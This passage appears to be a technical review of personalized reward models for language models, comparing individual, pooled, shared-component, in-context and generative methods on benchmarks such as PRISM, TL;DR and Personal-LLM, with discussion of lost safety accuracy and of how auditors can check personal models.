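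A developer may be unable to check the data behind a personal model, and the person who holds the model is unlikely to find many errors in it either. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty participants chose between pairs of responses and then explained their choices, but on some trials the page secretly showed them the response they had rejected. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. These participants were looking at choices they had made moments earlier, whereas the holder of a personal model would be checking old ones.

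### What the individual models learned

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open-weight language model from 2023, as the pooled and individual reward models. The table shows how accurate five of the eight methods were with the largest amount of training data. Random guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | P-SOUPS | Personal-LLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 62% | 65% |
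| Pooled reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Pooled data, with a user ID in the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Individual reward models | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Individual and shared learning combined | 86% | 88% | 68% |

The individual models did well on the simulated users. On P-SOUPS, opposing preferences cancelled out in the pooled model, and giving it the user's identity did not help. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) similarly reports that, without adapters, its reward model could not distinguish between users' preferences.

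Individual models need a lot of data, though. On Personal-LLM, their accuracy was 74% with 1,000 training examples, 81% with 10,000 and 86% with 100,000. Few people will compare even 1,000 pairs of responses. Dong and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the pooled model on 30 to 300 pairs from a new user, but this lowered its accuracy from 74% to 71–73%.

Combining each user's data with everyone else's raised accuracy over the individual models by two points on Personal-LLM and six points on the other two datasets. Sharing can lower accuracy when data are scarce and users want opposite things. With 1,000 examples from P-SOUPS, the combined method reached 55%, compared with 74% for the individual models.

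Why sharing usually helps is easier to see in a simpler problem. Some people give most responses a score near 80 out of 100, while others rarely go above 50. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, fitted a separate correction for each of 1,394 people in PRISM to convert a pooled model's scores into that person's ratings. Raj then moved each person's estimate towards the population average, giving the personal estimate a weight of

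$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

Here τ² measures how much people really differ, and V is the uncertainty in one person's estimate. V is large when a person has given few ratings, so the population average gets most of the weight, which shifts to the person's own data as ratings accumulate. Compared with one correction for everyone, separate corrections reduced the prediction error by 7.0% and blended ones reduced it by 8.6%. This method only rescales scores, so it does not help a model pick the response someone prefers. But an individual reward model is more vulnerable to noise because it has far more parameters to estimate from the same few choices.

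On TL;DR, the only dataset with real annotators, individual models did slightly worse than the pooled model. Both did worse than an existing reward model that wasn't trained on these annotators' choices. The combined method scored four points higher than the pooled model, so there may be some personal taste to learn, but there is no evidence that the individual models captured it or any tacit knowledge that the pooled model lacked.

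### The user whom the pooled model gets wrong

The best argument for individual models comes from a result that the averages hide. User 8 in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority vote on only 33% of pairs. The pooled model predicted this user's choices with 35% accuracy, worse than chance, while the user's own model reached 71%. The combined method had the best average across users but reached only 57% for user 8. Borrowing from other users can therefore harm the person who differs most from them, even though it helps most people.

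Three of the eight users account for nearly all of the individual models' advantage in these per-user results. For the other five, the individual and pooled models performed about equally on average, and the pooled model did better for two of them.

Reversing the pooled model's rankings would have been right about 65% of the time for user 8. User 8's individual model was only six percentage points more accurate, so much of what it learned may be to prefer the opposite of what the others want. The individual model is still useful to user 8, because a pooled model cannot determine when to reverse its rankings.

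### The personalization tax

A model that can depart from majority taste can also depart from the majority's judgments about safety. To test for this, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already scored well on safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. They then measured the share of pairs it ranked correctly on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. They call any loss of general ability after this training the personalization tax.

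| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| P-SOUPS, individual | 82% | 77% | 76% |
| P-SOUPS, pooled | 70% | 58% | 65% |
| Personal-LLM, individual | 88% | 83% | 94% |
| Personal-LLM, pooled | 83% | 75% | 91% |
| TL;DR, individual | 93% | 84% | 97% |
| TL;DR, pooled | 87% | 83% | 95% |

According to the paper's summary, the decline is up to 20% on safety and reasoning. In the detailed results, however, the individual models' 20-point drop on P-SOUPS is in chat. They lose at most 10 points in safety and seven in reasoning. Their scores on TL;DR hold steady.

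The name "personalization tax" is also somewhat misleading, because on all three datasets a pooled model fine-tuned on the same data lost more safety and reasoning than separate models for each user. On P-SOUPS, the pooled model lost 22 points in safety and 26 in reasoning, and it learned nothing about what the users wanted.

### Forgetting or conflict?

One possible cause is forgetting, since training on a narrow task can overwrite abilities that the new data don't use. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes how fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its safety behaviour. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) uses safety tests to measure forgetting for the same reason. Both papers study models that write responses, but a reward model is usually a language model with a different output, so it is probably vulnerable too.

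The other possibility is that what users prefer really does conflict with what is safe, even if they do not want dangerous answers. For example, someone who likes detailed responses may train a model to score detail highly, and the model may then rank detailed instructions for making a weapon above a short refusal.

The pooled results on P-SOUPS support forgetting as the main explanation for the loss of safety. If users' preferences for detail were the main cause, the pooled model should have lost less safety than the individual ones, because users who want more detail and users who want less cancel each other out. Instead, it lost more than twice as much. Contradictory labels may also do damage by repeatedly changing the weights without teaching the model anything consistent. In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped half the labels in a preference dataset, and the resulting reward model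 relied more on length to score responses.

Narrow training data cannot fully explain the forgetting, because the individual models forgot nothing when fine-tuned on TL;DR, which is about as narrow as a dataset can be. They also learned almost nothing from it, with an accuracy of 65% both before and after fine-tuning. Forgetting may depend on how much the new data change a model's behaviour.

Conflict could still contribute. The eight reward models in Personal-LLM may differ in how well they judge safety, and an individual model that copies one with poor safety judgments would reproduce them. Comparing safety scores for P-SOUPS users who want detail with scores for those who want brevity would help show whether conflict matters. Dong and colleagues report only averages across users, which could also hide one model that became much less safe than the rest.

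The answer matters for oversight because forgetting and a real conflict need different remedies. Adding safety examples during training may prevent forgetting, although *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* warns that too many can make a language model refuse harmless requests. If the conflict is real, someone has to decide when to override a user's preference.

Some drawbacks of personalization do not come from training. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that personalizing them with user profiles could lower their accuracy on benchmarks and made them more likely to agree with the user. Putting a profile in a model's input does not change its weights, so forgetting cannot explain these losses. The study tested chatbots rather than reward models, so it does not replicate the tax, but it suggests that preventing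 forgetting would not remove every drawback.

### Evidence from more people

Dong and colleagues' results come from 19 users, 14 of them simulated and perfectly consistent, and a 7-billion-parameter model that is now old. The model's age clearly affected at least one method, which showed it examples of a user's past choices. Accuracy was close to chance on all three datasets, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

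Later studies with more annotators also find small gains. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tested several personalized methods, though not individual reward models, on 1,287 people from PRISM and 40 annotators from TL;DR. On PRISM, the pooled model was 64.4% accurate and the best personalized method was 65.3% accurate. On TL;DR, with 100 training pairs per annotator, they were 67.8% and 69.6% accurate. Most of the other methods barely improved on the pooled model, and several did worse.

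*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) divided 21 TL;DR annotators into two groups by the similarity of their preferences and trained a reward model for each group. The group models scored 53.2% and 52.7%, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three scores are so close to chance that we can conclude little from the differences.

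*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests wider gaps between people by pairing a response that meets a particular user's written criteria with one deliberately written to ignore them. The best general-purpose model still chose correctly up to 76% of the time without seeing information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Human raters also found the preferred responses somewhat more helpful in general, which would let a model score well without modelling the individual. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it cannot test individual reward models.

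The available data make a better test difficult. PRISM has many people but, after filtering, an average of only six conversations per person. The 40 annotators in TL;DR supplied about 3,750 pairs each, enough to train individual models, but they only compared summaries of Reddit posts, and people mostly agree on which summary is better.

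## Personal reward models built from shared components

Training a separate reward model for each person takes far more comparisons than most people will ever make. A cheaper design keeps nearly all of the model in common. A central developer trains a few base reward functions, or components, on everyone's choices. Each person then gets only a short list of weights, which set how much each component counts for them. As *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) formulates it, the score of response y to prompt x for user u is a weighted sum:

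$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is one of the K components and $w_{u,k}$ is the user's weight for it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) recommends making the shared part much larger than the personal part, so that the model can adapt quickly to a new user. Training finds the K functions that best predict the choices in the data, so the components do not come with names.

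### An example with two components

Suppose one component happens to track detail and the other warmth, and response A scores 0.8 higher than response B on detail but 0.5 lower on warmth. For a user who weights detail at 1 and warmth at 0.2, A's overall score is higher by 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into a .67 probability that this user prefers A. For a user with weights of 0.1 and 1, the difference is 0.08 − 0.5 = −0.42 and the probability is .40. The model therefore predicts that the first user is more likely to prefer A and the second B, although it uses the same components for both.

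A new person's weights come from ordinary reward-model training with the components held fixed. Write Δ for the component differences between the chosen and the rejected response, and p for the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. Each choice then moves the weights by

$$\alpha\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

where α is the step size. Someone who starts with weights (0.5, 0.5) has a .54 probability of choosing A. If they do choose it, a step with α = 1 moves their weights to about (0.87, 0.27), and the probability rises to .64.

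If two responses differ only in that one is funny, and neither component measures humour, both score differences are zero. The model then predicts .50 for every user, whatever their weights. The update is also zero, so a user could pick the funny response a thousand times without their weights changing. Real components will rarely give two responses exactly the same scores, so in practice the model would base its prediction on small differences unrelated to the user's reason for choosing.

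### Models that infer a user vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) developed an early version of the idea, without weighted sums, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*. They trained an encoder to compress a few of a person's labelled pairs into a vector, which the reward model takes as an extra input. They tested this on constructed users, such as one type that always prefers the more helpful response and another that always prefers the more honest one. On pairs where the types disagreed, a small pooled model scored 50% and theirs scored 75%.

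However, a personal reward model can ignore the vector and behave like a pooled model. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the experiment with four constructed types and found that the encoder produced the same vector for everyone. Accuracy was 57%, the same as for a pooled model. They tested for this problem by reversing all of a user's choices, which roughly reversed the vector's sign in a working model but left it unchanged in a collapsed one. Training the encoder to reverse the sign in this way raised accuracy to about 62%. *VISTA* (2026), which infers people's values from survey answers, uses the same fix.

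### PAL

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, treat each person as a mixture of K prototypes, each of which represents a typical set of preferences. In the version they recommend as a default, a network f turns a response into a list of numbers, and each prototype $g_k$ turns the prompt into a list of the same length that represents what such a user would want. The score measures how well the response matches the person's own mixture:

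$$r_u(x,y) = f(y)\cdot\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,g_k(x)$$

This is the same weighted sum as before, with $f(y)\cdot g_k(x)$ as the components. PAL also requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one.

Training starts with random networks and random user weights. At each step, the program draws a batch of choices from all users, mixes the prototypes according to each user's weights and scores both responses in each pair. It then adjusts f, the prototypes and the weights together to reduce errors in predicting the choices. Everyone's choices shape f and the prototypes, while a person's weights depend directly only on that person's choices. For a new user, the program freezes f and the prototypes and fits only the K weights to that user's pairs. Until the user has judged any pairs, it can use the average weights of existing users.

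Chen and colleagues tested PAL on a version of the TL;DR summaries in which most users prefer the longer summary and the rest prefer the shorter one. With two prototypes, PAL was 92.8% accurate for the ten users in its training data and 91.6% accurate for 31 new users after ten pairs from each. With one prototype, it was 60% accurate for the training users. An earlier method that gives each user a learned representation fell from 91% on its training users to 55% on new ones because it had no way to adapt to them.

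Ten pairs are evidently enough to tell which of two known types a person belongs to. But the researchers generated the labels from summary length, a preference that can be stated in one short sentence, and every new user matched a type already in the training data. The experiment therefore could not have revealed tacit knowledge or any preference that the prototypes lacked.

PAL had little to personalize in data from real choices. On Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, Chen and colleagues used PAL with a single prototype, which makes it a pooled reward model, and still beat the previous best model by 2.5 percentage points. Users in the training data who judged the same pair of images agreed on 94% of pairs. Chen and colleagues attribute this agreement to the strict instructions given to the people who label such datasets, which make the data reflect the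 standards of whoever wrote the instructions.

### Meta Reward Modeling

*One Adapts to Any* introduces Meta Reward Modeling, which uses two components and aims to learn starting weights that adapt well to anyone in a single learning step. Each training round takes two users and splits each one's pairs into a small part (10%) and a large part (90%). An inner loop copies the shared starting weights and takes one step on the small part, much like the step in the example above. An outer loop tests the adapted weights on the large part and uses the errors to improve both the starting weights and the components. To adapt to a new person, the program begins with the finished starting weights and takes the same kind of step on that person's pairs, keeping the components fixed.

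The outer loop also gives more weight to users whom the model predicts badly, by multiplying each user's loss by a factor that is close to one for high losses and smaller for low ones. This weighting had little effect on the users it was meant to help. Among the worst-served tenth of new users in PRISM, accuracy was 37.9% with the weighting and 37.2% without it.

The model's accuracy could fall below 50% for these people by chance, even if their tastes are not unusual. If the model were 65% accurate for everyone and each person had 15 test pairs, the lowest-scoring tenth would still average about 43%. Someone who chooses inconsistently can also have a high loss, and giving that person more influence over the components would only add noise.

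### The fragmentation objection

The suspicion that a local model is just the pooled model cut into smaller pieces can be stated precisely for this design:

1. A response affects a user's score only through its K component scores.
2. The developer fits the components to the pooled choices of the training users and fixes them before a new person arrives.
3. The new person's choices therefore set K weights and nothing else.
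4. If two responses have the same component scores, no set of weights can separate them.
5. So anything the person knows that the components do not record is lost, however many pairs the person supplies.

The argument is valid, and most of it is arithmetic. The second premise is the most open to dispute, because people in the training data do help shape the components. But their influence depends on how much of the data they supply, so one person with unusual standards among a thousand will barely change the components. Chen and colleagues accept a version of the conclusion, since PAL cannot represent a new user whose preferences are not a mixture of its prototypes. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proves results about personal reward models by assuming that everyone's true reward is a weighted sum of the same shared features, which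 rules out the problem from the start.

In principle, a good deal of people's knowledge could be lost. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) describes each response with 4,096 numbers taken from an existing reward model and usually uses eight components. This leaves at least 4,088 independent ways in which two responses can differ without changing any user's score. Most of them probably matter to nobody. The objection is correct that knowledge the shared components don't capture is lost, but how much of it people have is an empirical question.

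### Do more components or better methods help?

One defence of the design is that developers could add components until they cover what people care about. Because the components are trained on choices, they can learn standards that nobody could write down, as the full models in CreativePreferences did. Most people also supply so few preference pairs that a richer personal model would mainly learn noise.

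Chen and colleagues support the last point with a proof that, in a simplified version of PAL with enough training users, the number of pairs needed from each person grows with the number of prototypes rather than with the thousands of numbers that describe a response. This result is also a problem for the first reply, because every extra component requires more pairs from each person.

So far, extra components have helped little on real data. In *One Adapts to Any*, going from one component to two improved results slightly, and adding more did not help. The table gives that paper's results for users in the training data and for new users. In TL;DR, each training user supplied 100 pairs and each new user supplied 50.

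| Method | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users | TL;DR, training users | TL;DR, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 64.3% | 64.2% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 64.0% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| PAL | 61.7% | 61.4% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.8% | 64.9% | 68.7% | 69.0% |

Meta Reward Modeling's best results came from a newer base model than the pooled model's. When both use the same base, as in the table, its lead shrinks to between 0.5 and 1.2 points. The method works as well for new users as for training users, which shows that it adapts well. It also means that training users gained nothing from helping to shape the components, as one would expect if the components mostly capture what users have in common.

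*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) treats each person's weights as uncertain to make better use of scarce data. Someone with three pairs gets a less certain estimate than someone with nineteen, and the training loss gives uncertain scores less influence. This method beat a pooled model by 1.7 points on PRISM and by 2.0 on TL;DR with 150 pairs per training user. On the most diverse simulated users in Personal-LLM, it reached 95% for both training and new users, compared with 90% for the pooled model. The method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* reached 94% for training users but only 81% for new ones, so when people differ, a poor estimate of a new person's weights can be worse than no personalization.

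### Removing the personal part

A personalized method can beat a pooled model without learning anything personal, if it happens to train the shared part better. Eldagla and colleagues separated the two by writing each user's weights as a population average plus a personal deviation:

$$w_u = \bar{w} + \delta_u$$

After fitting the model, they set every personal deviation to zero and measured accuracy again. The test covered 200 users, with a median of 225 pairs each, from Community Alignment, a collection of choices by people in five countries. The full model was 3.0 points more accurate than the existing reward model it was built on. Setting the deviations to zero changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so nearly all of the gain came from the shared part. The result was the same for users with at least 250 pairs. For 60 new users, fitting personal weights was never more accurate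 than giving everyone the population average, and with only five pairs it was 1.2 points worse. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, the model fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than the model fitted to another person chosen at random.

Eldagla and colleagues planted preferences to test whether the method could detect them. They built 60 simulated users with conflicting tastes, and on one test split the personal models were 91% accurate, compared with 52% for a single model shared by all users. When they added opposing preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method would therefore have detected strong disagreements of this kind, but it might have missed weaker ones. It matched only about half of even the simulated users to their own planted preferences.

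They also found a formatting error in the published code for LoRe, another weighted-sum method. The code wrapped rejected responses in brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the formatting alone. Correcting the error lowered LoRe's accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

In *One Adapts to Any*, accuracy for new users rose as they supplied more preference pairs, so personal weights may help somewhat. But the total advantage over the pooled model is about one point.

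Such small effects could mean that people in these datasets hardly differ in any stable way, or that they differ in ways that the components, or the base model underneath them, do not capture. The second possibility is the fragmentation objection. Dong and colleagues' tests of individually trained models provide some evidence against it, because training could change all of the models' weights and they still failed to beat a pooled model on real TL;DR annotators. But TL;DR is poorly suited to testing for local knowledge because, according to Chen and colleagues, the researchers who collected it kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough.

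### What an auditor can check

This design makes oversight easier because an auditor can test one set of components instead of thousands of separate models. Meta Reward Modeling adds only two numbers per person. Suppose the auditor has pairs that each consist of a refusal and a dangerous answer. If every component scores the refusal higher, so will the reward model of every user whose weights are zero or positive, as long as at least one is positive. The auditor then has to examine only the pairs on which the components disagree.

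In the two-component example, suppose a refusal scores 0.6 higher than a dangerous answer on warmth and 0.5 lower on detail. The model ranks the dangerous answer higher for anyone whose weight on detail is more than 1.2 times their weight on warmth. This includes the user with weights (1, 0.2) but not the one with weights (0.1, 1). An auditor with the list of weights could find every such user without reading anyone's preference pairs. To check individually trained models for the same fault, or for the personalization tax, the auditor would have to test them one at a time.

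PAL rules out negative weights, Eldagla and colleagues allow them, and nothing in Meta Reward Modeling's update prevents them. They are useful for users whose preferences are the opposite of other people's, like user 8 in Personal-LLM. With one component and simulated users who often disagreed, Eldagla and colleagues' method was 89% accurate, while LoRe, which forbids negative weights, was at chance. But a negative weight can reverse a safety ranking. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted a single component to real users, 13 of 1,000 fits produced a negative weight, so the model reversed all of the population's rankings for those users. A developer could catch this by checking the weight's sign, but *One Adapts to Any* acknowledges that its method enforces no safety constraints.

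Individual components are harder to interpret. In the example, we could replace the detail component with the sum of detail and warmth, and change the weights from (1, 0.2) to (1, −0.8). Every score would stay the same, but the user would now appear to dislike warmth. Eldagla and colleagues prove this in general for their model and conclude that its individual components have no meaning. Only the complete scoring rule, for the population or for one user, has meaning.

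Labels for that rule are also unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues compared the population's scoring rule with concepts such as confidence and repetition, defined by example texts that a language model wrote. When a different model wrote the examples, the direction that represented repetition partly reversed. Auditors should therefore rely on how the components rank test pairs and be wary of any labels given to them.

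The fixed components limit what a new user can teach the model. If a user's choices favour a dangerous trait that no component records, adjusting their weights cannot make the model reward that trait, for the same reason that it could not learn the other person's preference for funny responses.

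## Reward models that read a person's past choices

A program can personalize a reward model through its prompt, without storing anything about the person in the model's weights. It puts some of the person's earlier preference pairs in the prompt, labels the chosen and rejected responses, and then adds the new response to score. Everyone uses the same reward model, and only the prompt text differs. This relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples without further training. For example, in *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to infer a personal reward function from a few labelled examples.

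The approach is convenient because a new pair takes effect as soon as it is in the prompt, and deleting the pair removes its influence. It also doesn't need the short list of weights used in component models. But a person's history also shows what they asked about and which responses they happened to see, and a reward model could rely on those instead of the person's choices.

### Swapping the labels

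In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models use the choices. They fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B, as reward models that are given four of a user's pairs before scoring a response. All the users were simulated. One dataset, UF-P-2, uses Poddar and colleagues' two types of user, who prefer either helpfulness or honesty. UF-P-4 adds users who prefer instruction following or truthfulness. The third dataset is a version of Personal-LLM in which each user is a different mixture of ten existing reward models.

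After training, the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some or all of the four pairs in the user's history, without changing the text of the prompts or responses. They kept only the swaps after which every simulated user who fitted the new labels would prefer the other response in the pair to be judged. On average, 14.05% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap changed, although all of them should have.

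The models did use the history. On UF-P-2, the Qwen model's accuracy on its training data was 48% without the history and 97% with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the questions a user had asked before.

To build the datasets, the researchers drew four pairs for each training example from a pool of 100, which allows about 3.9 million combinations. UF-P-2 has only 7,516 training examples, so nearly every one had a unique set of pairs. A model could therefore memorize the right answer for each set without using the labels on the pairs. That would not help with new examples, on which the Qwen model's accuracy was only 53%, compared with 50% for a pooled model.

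This low accuracy also helps explain the 85.95%. If a model does barely better than guessing, most of its correct predictions are lucky, and there is no reason to expect them to change when the labels are swapped. On UF-P-2, the reversal test therefore mostly confirms what the test accuracy already showed. The test is more informative for a model that scores well, because high accuracy can come from majority taste or from the topics a person asks about. Swapping the labels keeps both of these constant and changes only what the person chose. No other available test isolates a person's choices so directly, and anyone who can edit the prompt can run this one.

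Results for real people would be harder to interpret. If someone chose a correct answer over a wrong one, swapping the labels would make them appear to prefer errors, and a good model might keep its prediction. Wang and colleagues could rule out ambiguous cases because they knew the rule behind every simulated choice, but there is no known rule behind real people's choices.

Explicitly instructing the model to pay attention to the labels did not reliably help. The share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 but fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4. Larger models may do better. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* reports that language models without special training performed poorly at inferring preferences from feedback in the prompt, and that fine-tuning improved models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues' models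 had at most about one billion parameters, so their 85.95% result may not apply to the models that companies now deploy.

### Turning each choice into a change in the weights

Wang and colleagues' remedy is a form of test-time training, which adjusts a few weights while the model is in use. It encodes which option the person preferred directly in the calculation, so the model no longer has to work out what the labels mean.

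The method adjusts a matrix W that already exists in the reward model, in every sixth layer. W starts with the same values for everyone. For each of a person's pairs, the model processes the chosen and rejected responses separately. At the end of each response, the layer produces a list of numbers that summarizes the prompt and the response. Call this list k⁺ for the chosen response and k⁻ for the rejected one. The update is

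$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+)^{\top} - \eta\, v\,(k^-)^{\top}$$

Here η is the step size, set to 0.5. The vector v is a direction in the layer's output that should raise the score, derived from the weights that turn the model's final output into a score. The ⊤ turns the column $k^+$ into a row, so $v(k^+)^{\top}$ is a matrix of the same shape as W.

When the adjusted W processes a new response with summary k, the added matrix contributes v multiplied by the dot product of k⁺ and k. This product is large if the new response resembles the chosen one. In the one-layer case that Wang and colleagues analyse, the history therefore changes the new response's score by

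$$c\,\sum_i (k_i^+ - k_i^-)\cdot k$$

where the sum runs over the person's pairs and c is a positive constant if v points towards higher scores. Resembling chosen responses raises the score, and resembling rejected ones lowers it.

If c = 1 and the only pair has k⁺ = (1, 0) and k⁻ = (0, 1), a new response A with summary (0.9, 0.2) gains 0.7 and a new response B with summary (0.3, 0.8) loses 0.5. The gap moves by 1.2 in A's favour, so if B was ahead by 0.5 before the adjustment, A now leads by 0.7. Swapping the labels reverses the adjustment, and B leads by 1.7.

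Wang and colleagues prove that swapping all the labels always reverses the personal adjustment in this one-layer case. The prediction changes only if the adjustment is larger than the shared model's margin. For example, if A had started 2 points ahead, it would lead by 3.2 with the original labels and still lead by 0.8 with the swapped ones. In the experiments, the swap changed 77.81% of initially correct predictions, compared with 14.05% when the history was in the prompt.

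Accuracy on new examples also improved. The table shows the results for the Qwen model.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% | 58.2% |
| Test-time training | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

Test-time training beat the best alternative by an average of 3.9 percentage points across both language models. Replacing the preference-based update with one based on next-word prediction reduced accuracy on UF-P-2 to 50.1%, so the gain comes from the choices. The method also scored responses 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the pairs in the prompt, because the model no longer has to process the history once W has changed.

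However, the users in UF-P-2 follow rules that are easy to state, as in PAL's test on summary length, so the result cannot be evidence of tacit knowledge. An accuracy of 75% is also modest, because the model only has to infer from four pairs which of two rules a user follows.

The fragmentation objection to component models also applies here. The one-layer formula reduces a person's whole history to a single list of numbers, the sum of the differences between k⁺ and k⁻. These numbers weight the features that the shared model computes. There are far more features than Meta Reward Modeling's two components, and the program finds the weights by addition instead of fitting them. But if two responses have the same values for all these features, no history can give them different scores.

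The sum also grows with every pair. In the example, five pairs like the first would move the gap by 6 points, enough to overturn a refusal that the shared model scored 5 points above the other response. An auditor who tested only the shared model would miss this. Wang and colleagues report no safety tests, so it is unclear how many real choices it would take to overturn a refusal.

### How long a choice took

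To capture how strong a preference is, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, add the time that the person took to choose. They use a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, so people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Let d be the true gap between the scores of two responses. Let z be +1 if the person picks the first response and −1 if they pick the second, and let t be the time taken. In suitable units,

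$$d = \frac{E[z]}{2\,E[t]}$$

where E stands for the average over repeated choices.

Sun and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer network given only labels can stay wrong about some people no matter how many of their choices it is given, and that adding response times removes this error. They attribute the error to the labels, but the network's simplicity also contributes, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to enough labels can recover score gaps.

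Response times may still help when there are few choices. Sun and colleagues tested this on 42 people who chose between gambles with food as the prize. They treated a small group of participants as new and gave the model 16 past choices. Accuracy for the new group was 63.1% with labels alone and 70.5% with response times, which people reveal without stating anything. This benefit may not carry over well to chatbots, because the time someone spends choosing between two long responses depends heavily on how long they take to read.

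### Writing the preferences out

Another approach is to have the model describe a person's taste before it scores any responses. P-GenRM, built at Alibaba by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), uses a person's past choices between pairs of responses and any preferences they have stated. It writes a short description of what the person probably wants in the current situation, turns this into weighted criteria, and scores the responses against them. The same person can get different criteria for different questions, such as brevity while driving and more expressive answers in a casual chat.

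The model learned to do this in three stages. It began by imitating evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model, after the researchers had filtered them. Then it practised with a reward of

$$R = 0.5\,P + O$$

where O is 1 if the model scored the chosen response higher and 0 otherwise, and P is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation covered the person's explicit preferences. The last stage added more of the difficult pairs and dropped P.

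Zhang and colleagues tested P-GenRM on real people's choices from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. An earlier team had filtered both datasets to keep users and questions suited to personalization. All the models in the table are based on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
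| Language model, past pairs in the prompt | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users' histories only | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 runs plus 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Adding a person's past preference pairs to the prompt helped a little, but accuracy was still well below that of a pooled reward model. P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and by 2.0 on PRISM. Averaging 16 runs and adding scores based on the histories of eight similar users raised its accuracy by about three more points.

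When P-GenRM had only the similar users' histories, its accuracy fell below the pooled model's on both datasets, so a person's own history contains something that similar people's histories do not. This is some of the better evidence so far that a model can learn about real individuals. But a person's own history also differs in its topics, and Zhang and colleagues did not swap the labels, so the advantage may come from the topics rather than the choices.

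They also compared inferred preferences with stated ones, using o3 as the judge on a sample of PRISM. Without information about the user, o3 was 62.4% accurate. Accuracy rose to 64.2% with users' own instructions for how an AI should behave, and to 64.0% with a description that o3 inferred instead. It reached 66.2% with both, plus users' ratings of how much they valued qualities such as fluency and safety. As in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past behaviour seems to add something that people had not written down. Since o3 could put it into words, this is weak evidence for tacit knowledge. P-GenRM loses any taste that cannot be described when it writes its criteria, much as the criteria model in CreativePreferences lost some of what readers liked in stories.

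Written descriptions have an advantage for oversight because people can review and edit them, as Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*. They trained a model to summarize each user in text and found that the summaries worked better than full histories when the topic of conversation changed. In Wang and colleagues' tests with smaller models, however, summaries did slightly worse than full histories.

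A model's score may not depend on the readable description it produces. P-GenRM writes its final scores as text, and its training rewards criteria that match the user's preferences but does not check that the scores follow from those criteria. An auditor could test this by editing a criterion, for example from "prefers detail" to "prefers brevity", and seeing whether the ranking changes.

### Reading a benchmark score

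Accuracy figures for personal reward models are easy to misread. Ma and colleagues built Personalized RewardBench from 2,830 questions, and the best score on it is 75.94%, which Google's Gemini-3-Flash reached on questions about lifestyle and personal development. The model had no information about the user, so it must have relied on the general quality of the responses or on other clues in the text.

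The responses contained some clues of this kind. A simple classifier using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" picked the right response up to 65% of the time. Gemini-3-Flash also generated all the responses in the benchmark, which may have given it an advantage over other models.

When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the user's actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. They attribute the remaining gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that models fail to infer. The high accuracy is less surprising given that the same model had written the responses to follow or avoid those criteria. The result shows that a model can apply criteria it is given, but not that those criteria capture everything a person wants.

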